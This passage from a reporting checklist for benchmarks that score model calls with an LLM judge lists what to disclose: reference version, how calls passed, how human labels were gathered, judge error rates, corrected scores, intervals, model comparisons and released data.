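2. **Benchmark and date.** Give the version of the references and the date of the run, and state whether the scorer used live APIs.
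3. **How calls passed.** Report how many calls passed by exact match, by identical response and by the judge's decision, and how many passed only after a retry.
4. **Human labels.** Explain how the builder chose the labeled calls, how many came from each model, who labeled them and how often the labelers agreed. Confirm that nobody used the same labels to adjust the judge's prompt.
5. **Judge errors.** Report sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, with intervals and the underlying counts.
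6. **Raw and corrected scores.** Publish both, name the correction method, and state whether the models shared one set of error rates.
7. **Uncertainty.** Give a 95% interval and list what it covers, such as the choice of tasks, the human labels and repeated runs. For benchmarks with several versions of each task, also give the number of originals.
8. **Comparisons.** Report the task-by-task difference between models with its own interval. If the interval includes zero, or the judge's error rates clearly differ between the models, don't name a winner.
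9. **Saved data.** Release the calls, references, verdicts and human labels.
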